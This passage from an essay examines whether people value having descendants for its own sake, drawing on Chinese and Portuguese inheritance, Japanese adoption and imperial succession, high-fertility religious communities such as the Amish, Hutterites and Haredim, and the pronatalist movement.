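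The duty does not seem to have led couples to have as many children as possible. James Lee and Wang Feng argued in *One Quarter of Humanity* (1999) that married women in China had fewer births than married women in western Europe before industrialisation, partly because couples spaced them out and stopped early. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf disputed this and blamed poverty and poor nutrition. Lee, Wang and Campbell estimated that parents in the Qing imperial lineage killed about a tenth of their newborn daughters. Hunger is a less likely explanation there, because members of the lineage received state stipends.

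In China, a man without a son usually adopted one from a brother or another male-line relative. The boy already existed, so adopting him added nothing to the man's inclusive fitness unless the inheritance later helped the boy have more children. A sister's son is as closely related as a brother's son, so Hamilton's rule gives them equal weight, but Chinese law and custom ruled out a sister's son as an heir because he belonged to another family's line.

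### Convents, wars and younger sons

European nobles often had more children than estates to leave them. Boone (1986), in *Parental Investment and Elite Family Structure in Preindustrial States*, used a seventeenth-century collection of genealogies to follow more than 3,700 members of Portugal's 25 highest noble houses, born between about 1380 and 1580. He excluded children who died before adulthood. Families increasingly left their property to the eldest son (primogeniture), which had a large effect on his brothers.

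| Birth order | Share who married | Surviving children per man | Surviving children per married man |
|---|---|---|---|
| First son | 75% | 3.10 | 4.11 |
| Second | 61% | 2.30 | 3.52 |
| Third | 46% | 1.86 | 3.80 |
| Fourth or later | 39% | 1.66 | 3.78 |

Younger sons who married had nearly as many children as their eldest brothers, but most sons born third or later never married. Many went to fight in Morocco or India instead. By the mid-sixteenth century, close to a quarter of noblemen who reached adulthood died in war, and by the end of the period about 35 per cent of noblewomen entered convents.

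Boone interprets this as a strategy for keeping a lineage alive. About a third of noble children died before adulthood, so parents needed spare heirs, but if the spares survived, the family could not afford to give them all estates. He also thinks the highest families favoured sons because a rich man can have more children than a rich woman, but his evidence for this is weak. Among the married children of the top rank, men had an average of 4.09 surviving children and women 3.78, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

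Noble fathers seem to have lost especially many grandchildren by sending daughters to convents. Noblewomen who married within the sample had about 3.5 surviving children, so a father who sent a daughter to a convent to save her dowry gave up roughly that many grandchildren. Married men who obtained a leading title had 4.75 children, compared with 2.33 for married men who obtained none, so even if the dowry had bought a son a leading title, he would have had only about 2.4 more children. This comparison is rough, because a title also made a man more likely to marry and could pass to later generations, but few dowries can have bought anything as valuable as a leading title.

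### When a single heir protects the line

Leaving everything to one child can increase the number of descendants in the long run. Hrdy and Judge (1993), in *Darwin and the Puzzle of Primogeniture*, explain how this works when people need land to marry.

Suppose a family needs at least 20 acres to live on, roughly the minimum in eighteenth-century Connecticut, and a man with 80 acres has four sons. If he divides the land equally, all four can marry. But if each of them also has four sons and divides his share equally, the sixteen grandsons get five acres each and none can support a family. If the man and his successors instead leave all 80 acres to one son, one son in each generation can marry. The others receive a trade or a passage abroad, and any children they have add to the man's descendants.

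A family line grows larger when family size stays steady than when it varies around the same average, because family sizes multiply from one generation to the next. If each person has two children, the line has 2 × 2 = 4 members after two generations. If generations alternate between one and three children per person, the average is still two, but the line has 1 × 3 = 3 members. After ten generations, the steady line has 1,024 members and the alternating line has 243.

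Leaving all the land to a single heir is a poor strategy where land is free. If the sixteen grandsons could each clear 20 acres beyond the village, equal division would produce sixteen families. Settlers in Andover, Massachusetts, roughly followed this pattern. In the first generation, when forest surrounded the town, 96 per cent of fathers divided their land among two or more sons. By the third generation, when the forest had been cleared, only 58 per cent of fathers divided their land this way.

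However, people who only wanted their family to stay prosperous would have done the same. Thomas Cheesebrough, an eighteenth-century Connecticut clergyman, was worried about rank when he advised keeping the estate in one person's hands so that the family would not "sink into Obscurity" or come "under the Foot of every Scoundrel". Hrdy and Judge themselves say that people often measure success by prestige, wealth and land, which for men usually went with having more descendants. On this account, land and rank were proxies for reproductive success, as sugar was for nutrition.

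Among the Portuguese nobility, keeping a family's rank came into conflict with having more descendants. The number of titles hardly grew while the number of nobles did, and the average nobleman's surviving children fell from 3.25 in the first generation Boone studied to 1.51 in the fifth. The share of men with none rose from 28 to 61 per cent. Their families weren't short of food, and Portuguese peasants married and raised children on far less than a younger son of a great house could have obtained. He lacked enough property to marry as a nobleman, but a family that wanted descendants above all would have let him marry as a farmer.

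Charles Darwin understood natural selection as well as anyone alive, but this did not lead him to adopt reproductive success as his own goal. He disliked primogeniture and wrote to Alfred Russel Wallace in 1864, "Oh, what a scheme is primogeniture for destroying natural selection!" But he did not use his will to promote his own fitness. He left each of his five sons 12/74 of the bulk of his estate and each of his two daughters 7/74. His eldest son, who never had children, received the same share as the three brothers who did.

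### A male line can end while the family grows

Historians who describe families as dying out usually mean that the legitimate male line ended. Hrdy and Judge cite an estimate that a surname in the English Midlands had an 8 per cent chance of surviving from 1280 to 1700. They point out that genetic lines survive more often than male ones, and the difference can be very large.

Suppose every couple has exactly two children who grow up and marry, and that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl. A man's male line ends at once if both are girls, which has a probability of 1/4. Let q be the probability that a male line has ended after n generations. Each child then ends the line either by being a girl, with probability 1/2, or by being a boy whose own line ends within the next n generations, with probability q/2. After one more generation the probability is therefore

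((1 + q) / 2)²

Starting from q = 0, this gives 25 per cent after one generation, 39 per cent after two and 74 per cent after ten. If the descendants never marry each other, every founder has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. About three quarters of the founders would have failed as heads of a dynasty, although all of them would have had equal reproductive success.

Noblemen had good reason to worry about the survival of their houses even when their bloodlines were secure. *In the Name of the Father*, an economic model of inheritance, notes that medieval European elites sought a lasting way to identify themselves, with land that stayed attached to a family name. A daughter's children could continue the bloodline without preserving the link between land and name.

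### Adopting an heir

Adoption can separate these aims, because an adopted heir can continue a family's name, business or rites without having its genes. The Roman emperors Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian and Antoninus Pius each left the empire to an adopted son, although Trajan's adoption of Hadrian is doubtful. But none of the four had a living son of his own when he died. Marcus Aurelius, the next emperor, had a son, Commodus, and left the empire to him. Roman emperors seem to have adopted when they lacked a son, so their choices give little reason to think they were indifferent to blood descent.

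Japanese families adopt heirs even when they have sons. Japan registered 80,790 adoptions in 2000, and 98 per cent were of adults. Mehrotra, Morck and colleagues (2013), in *Adoptive expectations*, cite ethnographers who found that adopted sons had displaced biological ones in roughly a quarter to a third of the families they studied. Osamu Suzuki, who ran Suzuki Motor for decades, was born Osamu Matsuda and took the Suzuki name when he married into the family. He was the company's fourth adopted heir in a row. He then chose his son-in-law over his own son as his heir, saying the son-in-law was more capable.

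Mehrotra and colleagues examined whether such heirs were good for business by following 1,367 Japanese firms, nearly all those listed on the stock exchanges between 1949 and 1970, through to 2000. They grouped adopted sons and sons-in-law together as "non-blood heirs". Firms under these men earned an average annual return of 5.8 per cent on their assets, compared with 4.6 per cent under biological heirs and 7.1 per cent under founders. After adjustment for size, age, debt, industry and year, non-blood heirs still had higher returns than biological ones, but there was no clear difference in stock-market value, sales growth or employment growth. An analysis of individual successions suggested that non-blood heirs improved results, rather than simply being handed healthier firms. The possibility of adoption may also have made biological sons work harder.

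These families put the firm ahead of a son's claim to run it, but they did not usually give up descendants, because all but two of the adopted heirs in the study also married a daughter of the family. If a patriarch's son and daughter each have two children, he has four grandchildren, each with a relatedness to him of 1/4, whichever branch gets the company. Choosing the daughter's husband moves the inheritance from the son's children to the daughter's. A man who cared only about passing on his genes could agree to this, especially if the son-in-law would make the firm richer.

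A better test is an heir who does not marry into the family. Sons-in-law made up 55 per cent of people adopted in Japan in 1981, and some of the others were probably grandchildren or other relatives. But Japanese families may also adopt a married couple. The house then has an heir and someone to tend its altar, but the next generation is not genetically related to the family. The anthropologist Matthews Hamabata described how a family head, asked about his lineage, would point to the ancestral tablets on the household altar and conveniently forget which ancestors had been adopted.

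The adopted man makes the opposite exchange, giving up his name and his ancestors, but his children are just as closely related to him as they would have been otherwise, and they will be richer. Someone who wanted reproductive success should envy him. Yet a daughter whose family was planning such a marriage told Hamabata that only an unusually ambitious man would cut himself off from his household's history.

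### The Japanese throne

Japan's imperial family has a stricter succession rule than the country's business families. Only men descended from emperors entirely through men can inherit the throne, so Emperor Naruhito's only child, Princess Aiko, cannot succeed him. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan enshrines in law male-only succession for its shrinking imperial family*, reports that parliament confirmed the rule by law in July 2026, when only five of the family's sixteen members were men. The law also lets the family adopt unmarried men from eleven branches that left it in 1947. According to Jiji Press' *Japan's Revised Imperial House Law to Take Effect Oct. 24* (2026), the adopted men cannot become emperor, but their male descendants can.

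The men in these branches share a male-line ancestor with the emperor about 600 years ago. Jiji Press' *Slew of Challenges Await after Imperial House Law Revision* (2026) quotes an opposition politician who put the distance at 36 to 38 degrees of kinship, meaning steps between parent and child. Through that ancestor, even the closest would have a relatedness to the emperor of

(1/2)³⁶ ≈ 1 in 69 billion

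while Aiko's is 1/2. Some men of the Higashikuni branch are much closer relatives, because they also descend from Emperor Hirohito through his eldest daughter. The succession rule gives that connection no weight.

A male-line rule preserves one piece of DNA, the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son almost unchanged. This can't have been the original purpose, since Japan wrote the rule into law in 1890, before biologists had discovered sex chromosomes. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi defends the male bloodline as the only source of the emperor's authority and legitimacy. Most of the public seems willing to do without it. In a March 2026 survey that Chai (2026) cites in *Japan's imperial reforms leave it out of step with other monarchies*, 61 per cent supported allowing a female emperor. Britain, Sweden and several other European monarchies now let an eldest daughter inherit ahead of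 her brothers. Their rules come closer to treating sons and daughters as genetically equal, though the succession still requires only one child, however many the monarch has.

The imperial court has also limited its own supply of heirs. Yamaguchi reports that until about a century ago, concubines bore half of all emperors. The court gave up concubinage under Emperor Taishō, presumably for respectability, and accepted a greater risk that the line would end.

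### What each institution keeps going

The conflicts above show what people protected when they could not have everything.

| Institution | What it mainly preserved | What people gave up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Moulay Ismail's harem | A large number of sons, and exclusive possession of women | Hundreds of daughters, if Busnot was right |
| Chinese ancestral duty | A male line to make the offerings | Some daughters, and sisters' sons as heirs |
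| Portuguese primogeniture | A title and estate in one line | Marriages of younger sons and many daughters |
| A single heir in New England | A farm large enough to support a family | Equal inheritance for the other children |
| Roman imperial adoption | The office, when an emperor had no son | Usually nothing |
| Japanese business adoption | The firm, the name and the household altar | A son's succession, and occasionally any genetic tie |
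| Japanese imperial succession | An unbroken male line | The emperor's own daughter as heir |

Only the harem came close to maximizing the number of descendants, and sex and jealousy explain much of how Ismail ran it. But the claim that elites consciously planned for their bloodlines is partly right. Many had a goal that extended generations beyond their own children and made sacrifices for it, as James Payor suspected when he argued that people had such a concept before genetics. Wanting a long line counts as valuing reproductive success in a broad sense, so some nobles and Confucian heads of families probably were exceptions to premise 2. However, the line they cared about was usually a single succession of men who held a name, an estate or a duty to their ancestors. A nobleman whose male line ended would have considered his house extinct even if he had a thousand living descendants through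 his daughters.

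## High-fertility religious communities

In a few religious communities, ordinary people still have very large families, although contraception is available and nearly everyone around them gave up such families long ago. An Amish carpenter in Ohio and his wife, for example, will probably have six or more children, as will their neighbors. Unlike a Portuguese nobleman, who might put a daughter in a convent to keep an estate whole, the carpenter has no estate to protect. If members of these communities value having descendants for its own sake, there are up to two million more exceptions to premise 2, which holds that human minds do not have the spread of genes as their goal.

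### The Amish

The Amish are Anabaptist Christians, who join the church by choosing baptism as adults. Their ancestors came to Pennsylvania from Europe in the eighteenth century. They live in the countryside, travel by horse and buggy, and restrict telephones and computers. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 Amish people in North America, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church. The demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State in an interview that Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, or 7.2 if married, based on records that cover about nine in ten Amish people.

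Family size and retention (the share of children raised in a community who stay in it as adults) together determine how fast such a group grows. Leaving aside converts and early deaths,

growth per generation ≈ (children per woman ÷ 2) × retention

A религious community's growth depends heavily on retention, the share of children who stay in the community. Its growth factor per generation is the number of children per couple, divided by two because each couple has to replace two people, and multiplied by the retention rate. With six children per couple and 85 per cent retention, the factor is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55. If a generation lasts 27 years, the group doubles in about 20 years, which matches Elizabethtown College's estimate.

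| Children per woman | Retention | Growth per generation | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | 20 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.80 | 32 |
| 6 | 40% | 1.20 | 103 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.90 | Never, because the group shrinks |

Amish preachers take the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply" literally. *Neighbors' social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish* (Shetler and Anderson, 2025) describes sermons that urge young adults to marry and have large families. Couples gain prestige by marrying and having a first child, and single or childless people have no equivalent way to gain it. This prestige gives people a strong reason to become parents, but not much reason to prefer nine children to seven.

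In *Amish fertility in the United States*, Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025) looked for signs that Amish couples limit how many children they have. When couples aim for a certain number of children, births within marriage fall unusually fast as women get older, because more couples have reached their target. Demographers measure this with an index that is near zero where couples do nothing to limit births. The index was clearly above zero for American women overall and only slightly above zero for most Amish women. There was essentially no sign of limiting births among those who spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the usual Amish language, and lived on farms without phones, who were probably the strictest. At their birth rates, a woman married throughout her fertile years would have about 11 children.

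These strict couples have no number of children at which they would stop, but neither does anyone who leaves the number to God. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would also look for ways to have more, such as marrying at 18 instead of about 21, the usual age for Amish women. Marrying earlier could add a child or two and shorten the time between generations. Yet Stone and colleagues found that Amish teenagers had fewer births than other American teenagers.

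### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are also Anabaptists, but they live in colonies that own everything in common, so the colony, not the parents, pays for each child. They oppose birth control. According to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, married women born up to the early 1900s averaged around ten children, and the colonies kept such careful records that demographers adopted the Hutterites as the standard example of unrestricted fertility.

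Hutterite birth rates began to fall in the 1960s and reached 4.8 births per woman by 1990, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Rod Janzen and Max Stanton, who wrote a history of the group, attributed this to later marriage, fewer children and more people leaving. Canada's 1971 census already showed Hutterite women in Alberta marrying later, and more of them never marrying. In 2002 Katherine White reported that women in one colony were using birth control.

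The recent census found 58,392 people in 544 colonies. It did not measure fertility, but the growth formula gives a rough estimate. Typical colony sizes suggest there were between 47,092 and 55,352 Hutterites in 2009, so their number grew by 5 to 24 per cent in 15 years. At that rate, the population would grow by a factor of 1.10 to 1.47 in a 27-year generation. If 85 per cent of children stay, women must be having between 2.6 and 3.5 children each. If only 70 per cent stay, the figure is between 3.1 and 4.2. Steven Nolt, who directed the census, thinks retention is lower than the 98 per cent of the 1970s but similar to that of the Amish.

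Nolt suggests that Hutterites have smaller families partly because colonies follow a standard building plan, so a couple can't add a room as an Amish family would. The expense of expansion may also discourage births, since a colony nearing 150 people has to buy land and build a second colony, and every birth brings that expense closer. Whatever the cause, Hutterites cut their average family size by more than half while keeping the same scripture and communal life. People who valued descendants above all would have had little reason to have fewer children, since the colony could still feed them.

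### Haredi Jews and child allowances

Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews follow a strict interpretation of religious law, and many of the men study the Torah full time. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) counts 1.45 million Haredim in Israel and reports that their fertility fell from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) counts 1.31 million, using an algorithm that identifies Haredim from schooling and other government records. An earlier report from the same institute, cited in Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, put fertility at 6.1, the lowest in 43 years.

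About 15 per cent of children born into Haredi society leave it as adults, according to Ynet's *For first time since Israel's founding, population growth falls below 1%*. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects that Haredi fertility will fall to 4.3 children per woman by the end of the 2030s. If that happened and retention stayed at 85 per cent, each generation would be 1.83 times the size of the one before, down from 2.76 times, and the population would take about 31 years to double, up from about 18.

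Jewish law is unusually precise about which children a man must have. The Mishnah, a law collection from around 200 AD, records a dispute over when he has fulfilled the command to be fruitful and multiply. The school of Shammai required two sons, while the school of Hillel, whose view prevailed, required a son and a daughter. Later codes add that a child who cannot have children does not count, and that grandchildren can stand in for a child who has died. This is closer to valuing reproductive success than anything in Amish preaching, because the duty concerns whether the line can continue. But two children are enough to fulfill the basic duty. The rabbis added a further duty to keep having children, and Haredi couples who want to delay a pregnancy often ask a rabbi for permission. Some Haredim also speak of large families as a way to rebuild the communities that the Nazis destroyed.

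Changes in Israel's child allowances show how much money affects people who live under this law. The allowance used to be much higher for a fifth or later child than for a first. In 2003 the government cut the monthly payment for a newborn fifth or later child from roughly 850 shekels to about 150. Alma Cohen, Rajeev Dehejia and Dmitri Romanov followed married women's births from 1999 to 2005 and compared periods when the allowance for the next child was higher or lower. In a 2007 working paper they estimated that the average allowance raised fertility by 7.8 per cent. Their 2013 version found a response in every religious group, including the ultra-Orthodox, but none among high-income families. Women near the end of their childbearing years also responded, so parents were not merely postponing births.

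For a woman who would otherwise have 6.5 children, an effect of 7.8 per cent is about half a child. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because the government also cut other benefits in those years and the data stop in 2005. Either way, the allowance explains little of the gap between Haredi women and other Jewish women in Israel, who have 2.2 children on average. The commandment also hasn't always led to the same number of children. The economist Eli Berman found that Haredi fertility rose from about 6.5 children per woman around 1980 to 7.6 in the mid-1990s, and he attributed part of the rise to government support for religious study.

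Regev and Miletzky attribute the recent decline in Haredi fertility to the cost of living, women's entry into more demanding jobs and growing concern for mothers' health. They think Haredim still consider large families ideal. Many Haredi couples seem to obey the commandment to have children while still weighing it against rent and exhaustion.

### Quiverfull

The Quiverfull movement is a loose network of conservative Protestants, mostly American, who reject all birth control. Its name comes from Psalm 127, which compares sons to arrows and calls a man happy if his quiver is full of them. Mary Pride's *The Way Home* (1985) and Rick and Jan Hess's *A Full Quiver* (1990) spread the idea that couples should trust God to decide how many children they have.

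Nobody has reliable figures for the movement's fertility or retention, because it has no membership list. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay checking the forecasts in political scientist Eric Kaufmann's 2010 book, reports his estimate that the core numbered in the tens of thousands. Kaufmann expected the movement to influence a much larger number of evangelical homeschoolers. But the share of American pupils who were homeschooled fell from 3.3 per cent in 2016 to 2.8 per cent in 2019, and fewer parents than before gave religious or moral instruction as a reason. Vision Forum, the organization at the centre of the movement, closed after its leader, Doug Phillips, resigned in 2013 over an affair. This evidence is indirect, but it makes rapid growth unlikely.

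Quiverfull writers are the most open about wanting to outnumber other people. The journalist Kathryn Joyce reported in 2006 that the Hesses had imagined eight million American Christian couples each having six or more children, and calculated that the group could number 550 million within a century. The projection holds only if almost nobody leaves. Over three generations of six-child families, 16 million parents would become 432 million people if every child stayed, but 54 million if half the children left each time. Nancy Campbell, who edits a magazine for Quiverfull mothers, told the American broadcaster NPR in 2009 that the womb is "a weapon against the enemy" and that Muslims were taking over countries by multiplying.

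This is explicit, numerical planning across generations, but the planners want more Christians. They would count a grandchild who became an atheist as a loss, even though that grandchild would carry as many of their genes as any other.

| Community | People | Children per woman | Retention | What teachers and members stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 421,200 | About 6 | 85% or more | Obedience to Genesis, and parenthood as part of adult life |
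| Hutterites | 58,392 | 4.8 in 1990, probably about 3 now | Probably close to the Amish rate | Obedience, including opposition to birth control |
| Haredi Jews in Israel | 1.31 to 1.45 million | 6.1 to 6.5 | About 85% | A commandment with a minimum number, and rebuilding a people |
| Quiverfull | Tens of thousands | Not known | Not known | Trust in God, blessing and outnumbering others |

### How a culture can carry the goal

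Most people get their religion from their parents. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, an analysis of international survey data, found that people were more religious if their mother or father had visibly practised the faith. Shared genes could account for some of this. But if belief does pass mainly from parents to children, any teaching that raises births produces more people who will hear that teaching. Suppose two villages are alike except that one forbids contraception, and couples there average six children while couples in the other average two. If all the children keep their parents' ways, the village that forbids contraception will be 27 times as large as the other after three generations, even if nobody in either village wants that result.

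Neighbours and leaders reinforce what parents teach. Amish churches look for ministers with orderly families, which in practice means men with several children. Shetler and Anderson compared 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio, to see whether couples living near such ministers had more children. This was true in strict churches among couples who had finished having children, and in lenient churches only among couples still likely to have them. The data come from a single period, so couples who already wanted many children may have settled near the ministers. Farmers also tend to have larger families, but Amish America's *Lancaster County Amish* reports that fertility in the county stayed high while the share of men who farmed fell steadily. The culture of large families there does not seem to depend on needing children to work the land.

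A religious leader can sometimes raise births without relying on parents to pass anything on to their children. In late 2007 Ilia II, the Patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, offered to personally baptize and become godfather to every third or later child of a married Orthodox couple. Registered births in Georgia rose 29 per cent, from about 49,000 in 2007 to about 63,000 in 2009. The offer works as a natural experiment because it gave parents no new reason to have a first or second child and did not apply to Georgia's Muslims. Lyman Stone argued in 2017 that the offer had probably caused a baby boom, since third and later births rose especially fast.

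The offer probably did not cause the whole increase. Georgia was getting better at registering births, its economy had been growing quickly, and births were also rising in Russia and Armenia. By the early 2020s the Patriarch had more than 40,000 godchildren, or roughly 3,000 a year. Even if none of them would have been born without his offer, they would account for only about a fifth of the 14,000 additional births a year. But he may also have made large families more respectable among couples who never came to a ceremony.

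Some of the couples in Georgia who responded to the Patriarch may just have had a planned child sooner. Vittorio Bassi and Imran Rasul found this pattern in Brazil after Pope John Paul II visited in October 1991 and spoke against contraception. Women surveyed after the visit were much less likely to say they intended to use it, and births rose by 1.6 per cent nine months later, but women did not have more children overall. The Georgian couples got a famous godfather for their child. That honour is a proxy in the same sense as the prestige of an Amish mother, and another leader could attach it to something else.

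### The same scripture with small families

Catholics, Muslims, Mennonites and most Jews also read or revere the command to be fruitful, or similar teachings, yet many of them have small families. *Religion and Fertility*, a study of Finnish registers, notes that Europe's Catholic countries once had high fertility and now have some of the lowest. The church still forbids artificial contraception, but *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* explains that Catholics largely stopped following that teaching and their families shrank to the size of other people's. In Muslim Tunisia, according to Sapir's *Faith and Fertility in Israel*, fertility is now nearly as low as in France. Iran's fell from more than six children per woman to about two in less than twenty years under clerical rule. The families of Mennonites in Kansas and Nebraska, who share Anabaptist beliefs with the Amish, have been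 shrinking since about 1870.

The sociologist Kevin McQuillan has tried to specify when religion affects births. *The Association between Religiosity and Fertility Intentions Via Grandparenting* summarizes part of his answer. A religion needs rules that bear on having children, directly or through the roles of men and women, and a way to enforce them, such as refusing a marriage or a baptism. A Catholic in Milan who takes the pill risks almost nothing, whereas an Amish woman who openly defied her church could lose her place in the only community she has known. Her neighbours would also notice if she broke the rules, because they visit constantly and take turns holding services at home.

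The Shakers, a Christian sect that Ann Lee brought from England to America in 1774, read the same Bible as high-fertility Christian communities but held that sex was the root of sin and required every member to be celibate. They therefore relied on converts and on orphans they took in. They grew to several thousand members before the middle of the nineteenth century, but most of the orphans left when they grew up, converts became scarce, and today two or three Shakers remain, in Maine. Their history shows why religious communities that last for several centuries tend to favour children. It also shows that people can adopt a religion that forbids reproduction as wholeheartedly as one that commands it.

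### Genes that spread with a religion

In 2011 the economist Robert Rowthorn asked what happens to genes when religious people have more children. In his model, culture alone determines how many children people have. A gene affects only how likely its carriers are to become or stay religious.

Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 religious adults carry the gene, compared with 40 per cent of 1,000 secular adults, so half of all adults carry it. Everyone marries within their own group. Religious couples have four children each and secular couples have two, for a total of 2,000 religious children and 1,000 secular ones. If each group's children carry the gene at the same rate as their parents, 1,200 + 400 = 1,600 of the 3,000 children are carriers, or 53 per cent. The gene has become more common even though carriers had no more children than non-carriers in their own group. Some of the children later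 leave the religion, but non-carriers are more likely to do so, so the religious group still has the higher share of carriers and the process repeats.

*Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* explains that Rowthorn gave carriers and non-carriers of a religiosity gene separate chances of joining or leaving a religious group, and assumed that people marry only those who share their religious allegiance. *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011) reports his conclusion that the gene eventually predominates even if many people leave, as long as the religious keep having more children. Rowthorn noted that the Amish have enough children to make up for those who leave, but Catholics and Anglicans in Europe and North America do not.

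One of Shoshannah Tekofsky's critics proposed a similar idea in the debate about whether anyone maximizes fitness. He thought selection would have great trouble building an abstract concept of fitness into a brain, just as it cannot wire in squaring numbers. But it can produce children who enjoy stacking stones and so learn how many will cover the floor of a hut. In the same way, he suggested, selection might favour people strongly drawn to the signs of a particular high-fertility culture, such as Mormonism. He added that the Amish might do even better if more of their young people came back after trying life outside.

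Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran argue that something like this is already happening to the Amish. They estimate that 18 to 24 per cent of young Amish used to leave, but that only 10 to 15 per cent do now. If those who leave are by temperament the least suited to Amish life, each generation becomes slightly more suited to it. A reader raised this in the comments on *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*. Replies objected that the outside world may have become less attractive to young Amish people, and that the traits Harpending and Cochran list, such as perseverance and respect for authority, concern fitting in rather than wanting children. Even when Amish couples used no birth control, those from large families had hardly more children than those from small ones. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites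 correlations of only 0.07 to 0.09 between the size of the family they came from and the number of children they had, for couples who married between 1820 and 1879.

Loyalty to a religious culture raises fertility only while that culture favours large families. Mormonism is an example. The sociologist Rodney Stark projected 63 million Mormons by 2080, assuming 30 per cent growth each decade, but membership grew by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The church recorded 121,000 new children in 2010 and 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. Utah, about two thirds Mormon, now has too few births to replace its population. People whose genes drew them to Mormon life would have had smaller families as the culture changed, while people who valued having descendants would have noticed the change and kept having children.

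Selection is still more likely to produce a stronger wish for children or a stronger attachment to a group than a wish for fitness itself. But Rowthorn's conclusion requires the fertility gap to last for many generations within one religion, and the Hutterites lost most of their gap in about two generations.

### Converts, adopted children and people who leave

The way members treat people who separate faith from descent is better evidence of whether they want descendants than the size of their families.

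Amish churches accept converts but do not seek them, and Anderson found only 154 in the past 70 or 80 years. If the Amish mainly wanted to increase their numbers, it would be strange for them not to seek converts. Some Haredi groups do seek recruits. Chabad, a Hasidic movement, sends thousands of couples around the world to bring secular Jews closer to religious practice. These couples spend most of their lives on this work, though the recruits add nothing to the couples' own line of descent. Many of the couples also have large families, so they see no conflict between the two duties, but their aim in both is to observe religious law.

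Adoption gives mixed evidence on whether members of these communities value genetic descendants for their own sake. The Talmud says that someone who raises an orphan is regarded as if they had given birth to the child. Most rabbis nevertheless hold that adopting does not fulfil the commandment to have children, and many infertile Haredi couples turn to IVF under rabbinic supervision. A preference for genetic descendants could explain this, but so could the wording of the commandment. Quiverfull families are not bound by the rabbinic rule, and some have adopted on a large scale. In the 2000s Campbell's magazine urged its readers to take in orphans from Liberia, and she adopted several herself. Adoption is compatible with the movement's aims of receiving children as blessings and raising them as Christians, even though it does not produce genetic descendants.

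How parents treat grown children who leave is a sharper test of whether they value reproductive success for its own sake, since those children are still just as closely related to them. Stone and colleagues note that most high-fertility groups shun or isolate relatives who leave, to varying degrees. An Amish father who refuses to eat with his daughter because she has left the church is not treating her as a way to pass on his genes. He could be discouraging his other children from following her. If leaving reduced a child's family from six children to two, each child who stayed because of the shunning would give him four more grandchildren. But the Amish defend the practice as a way to bring a sinner to repentance, and a man who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would also help his daughter with money and urge her to have as many children as she could.

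Most members of these communities seem to value obedience, belonging and the children they actually have. Some may also value having descendants for its own sake. Campbell told NPR that her great regret was that she and her husband had stopped at six children. This regret could come from wanting more descendants or from believing she had disobeyed God, but if she wanted descendants, her 35 grandchildren should have been some comfort.

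## The pronatalist movement

Members of the pronatalist movement want people in general to have more children. Malcolm and Simone Collins, an atheist couple in Pennsylvania, are among its best-known campaigners. Quiverfull parents leave the size of their families to God, but the Collinses plan to have at least seven children and explain why in terms of birth rates, inherited traits and natural selection. If learning about evolution leads people to adopt reproductive success as a goal, we would expect some pronatalist campaigners to have adopted it.

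### Conferences, politicians and polls

The movement's main gathering is the Natal Conference, or NatalCon, in Austin, Texas. About 100 people attended the first in December 2023. About 200 attended the second in March 2025, which sold out at $1,000 a ticket, according to Kearns (2025). The Institute for Family Studies' *The Pro-Baby Coalition of the Far Right* describes a mixture of far-right internet personalities, traditional Christians and people from Silicon Valley. The evangelical organisation Focus on the Family welcomed the event in its Daily Citizen.

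These groups disagree about how people should have children. The Collinses use IVF and choose among their embryos, and *Meet Pronatalists* (2023), by the anti-abortion group Students for Life, attacks them for it. Malcolm told The Guardian in 2024 that he had "quite a beef with anti-abortion people", because he thinks abortion bans give parenthood a bad image and do not raise birth rates for long. Jacobin's *"NatalCon" and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* (2025) argues that the coalition has no plausible plan to raise births by much.

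The movement's powerful sympathisers include Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk, who have both argued that more children are good for society. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to make IVF cheaper and easier to get, which the Daily Caller News Foundation reported alongside Republican efforts to encourage births. But the BBC's *The influencers who want America to procreate faster* described pronatalists as a fringe group, almost all on the political right.

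More Americans think a fall in births would harm the country than want the government to encourage births. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 8,750 American adults in September 2025. Zeale, a news site, reports that 53 per cent thought fewer people having children would harm the country, up from 47 per cent a year earlier. 32 per cent wanted the government to play any part in encouraging births. In AP-NORC's *Few concerned with declining birthrates* (2025), 12 per cent thought encouraging larger families should be a high federal priority, while about half thought the cost of child care should be.

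No pollster seems to have asked self-described pronatalists how many children they have or want. The Guardian reported that more than half of those at the first NatalCon had none yet, though many were young. Surveys of political attitudes are a rough substitute, because most conservatives are not pronatalists and becoming a parent may itself make people more conservative. *Is Intending to Have Children Rightist?* (2024) used the European Social Survey and found that people on the extreme right were more likely to intend to have a child within three years. PsyPost's *Conservative social attitudes are linked to higher fertility across 72 countries* describes Janko Međedović's finding that people with conservative attitudes had more children. Gallup found that Republicans' ideal family size had hardly changed since 2023, so the pronatalist campaign has not visibly changed what its likeliest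 supporters want.

### Births for the economy

Pronatalists have at least three aims: to protect the economy, to keep a culture or ethnic group alive, and to have more descendants of their own. Only the last aim resembles the criterion of natural selection.

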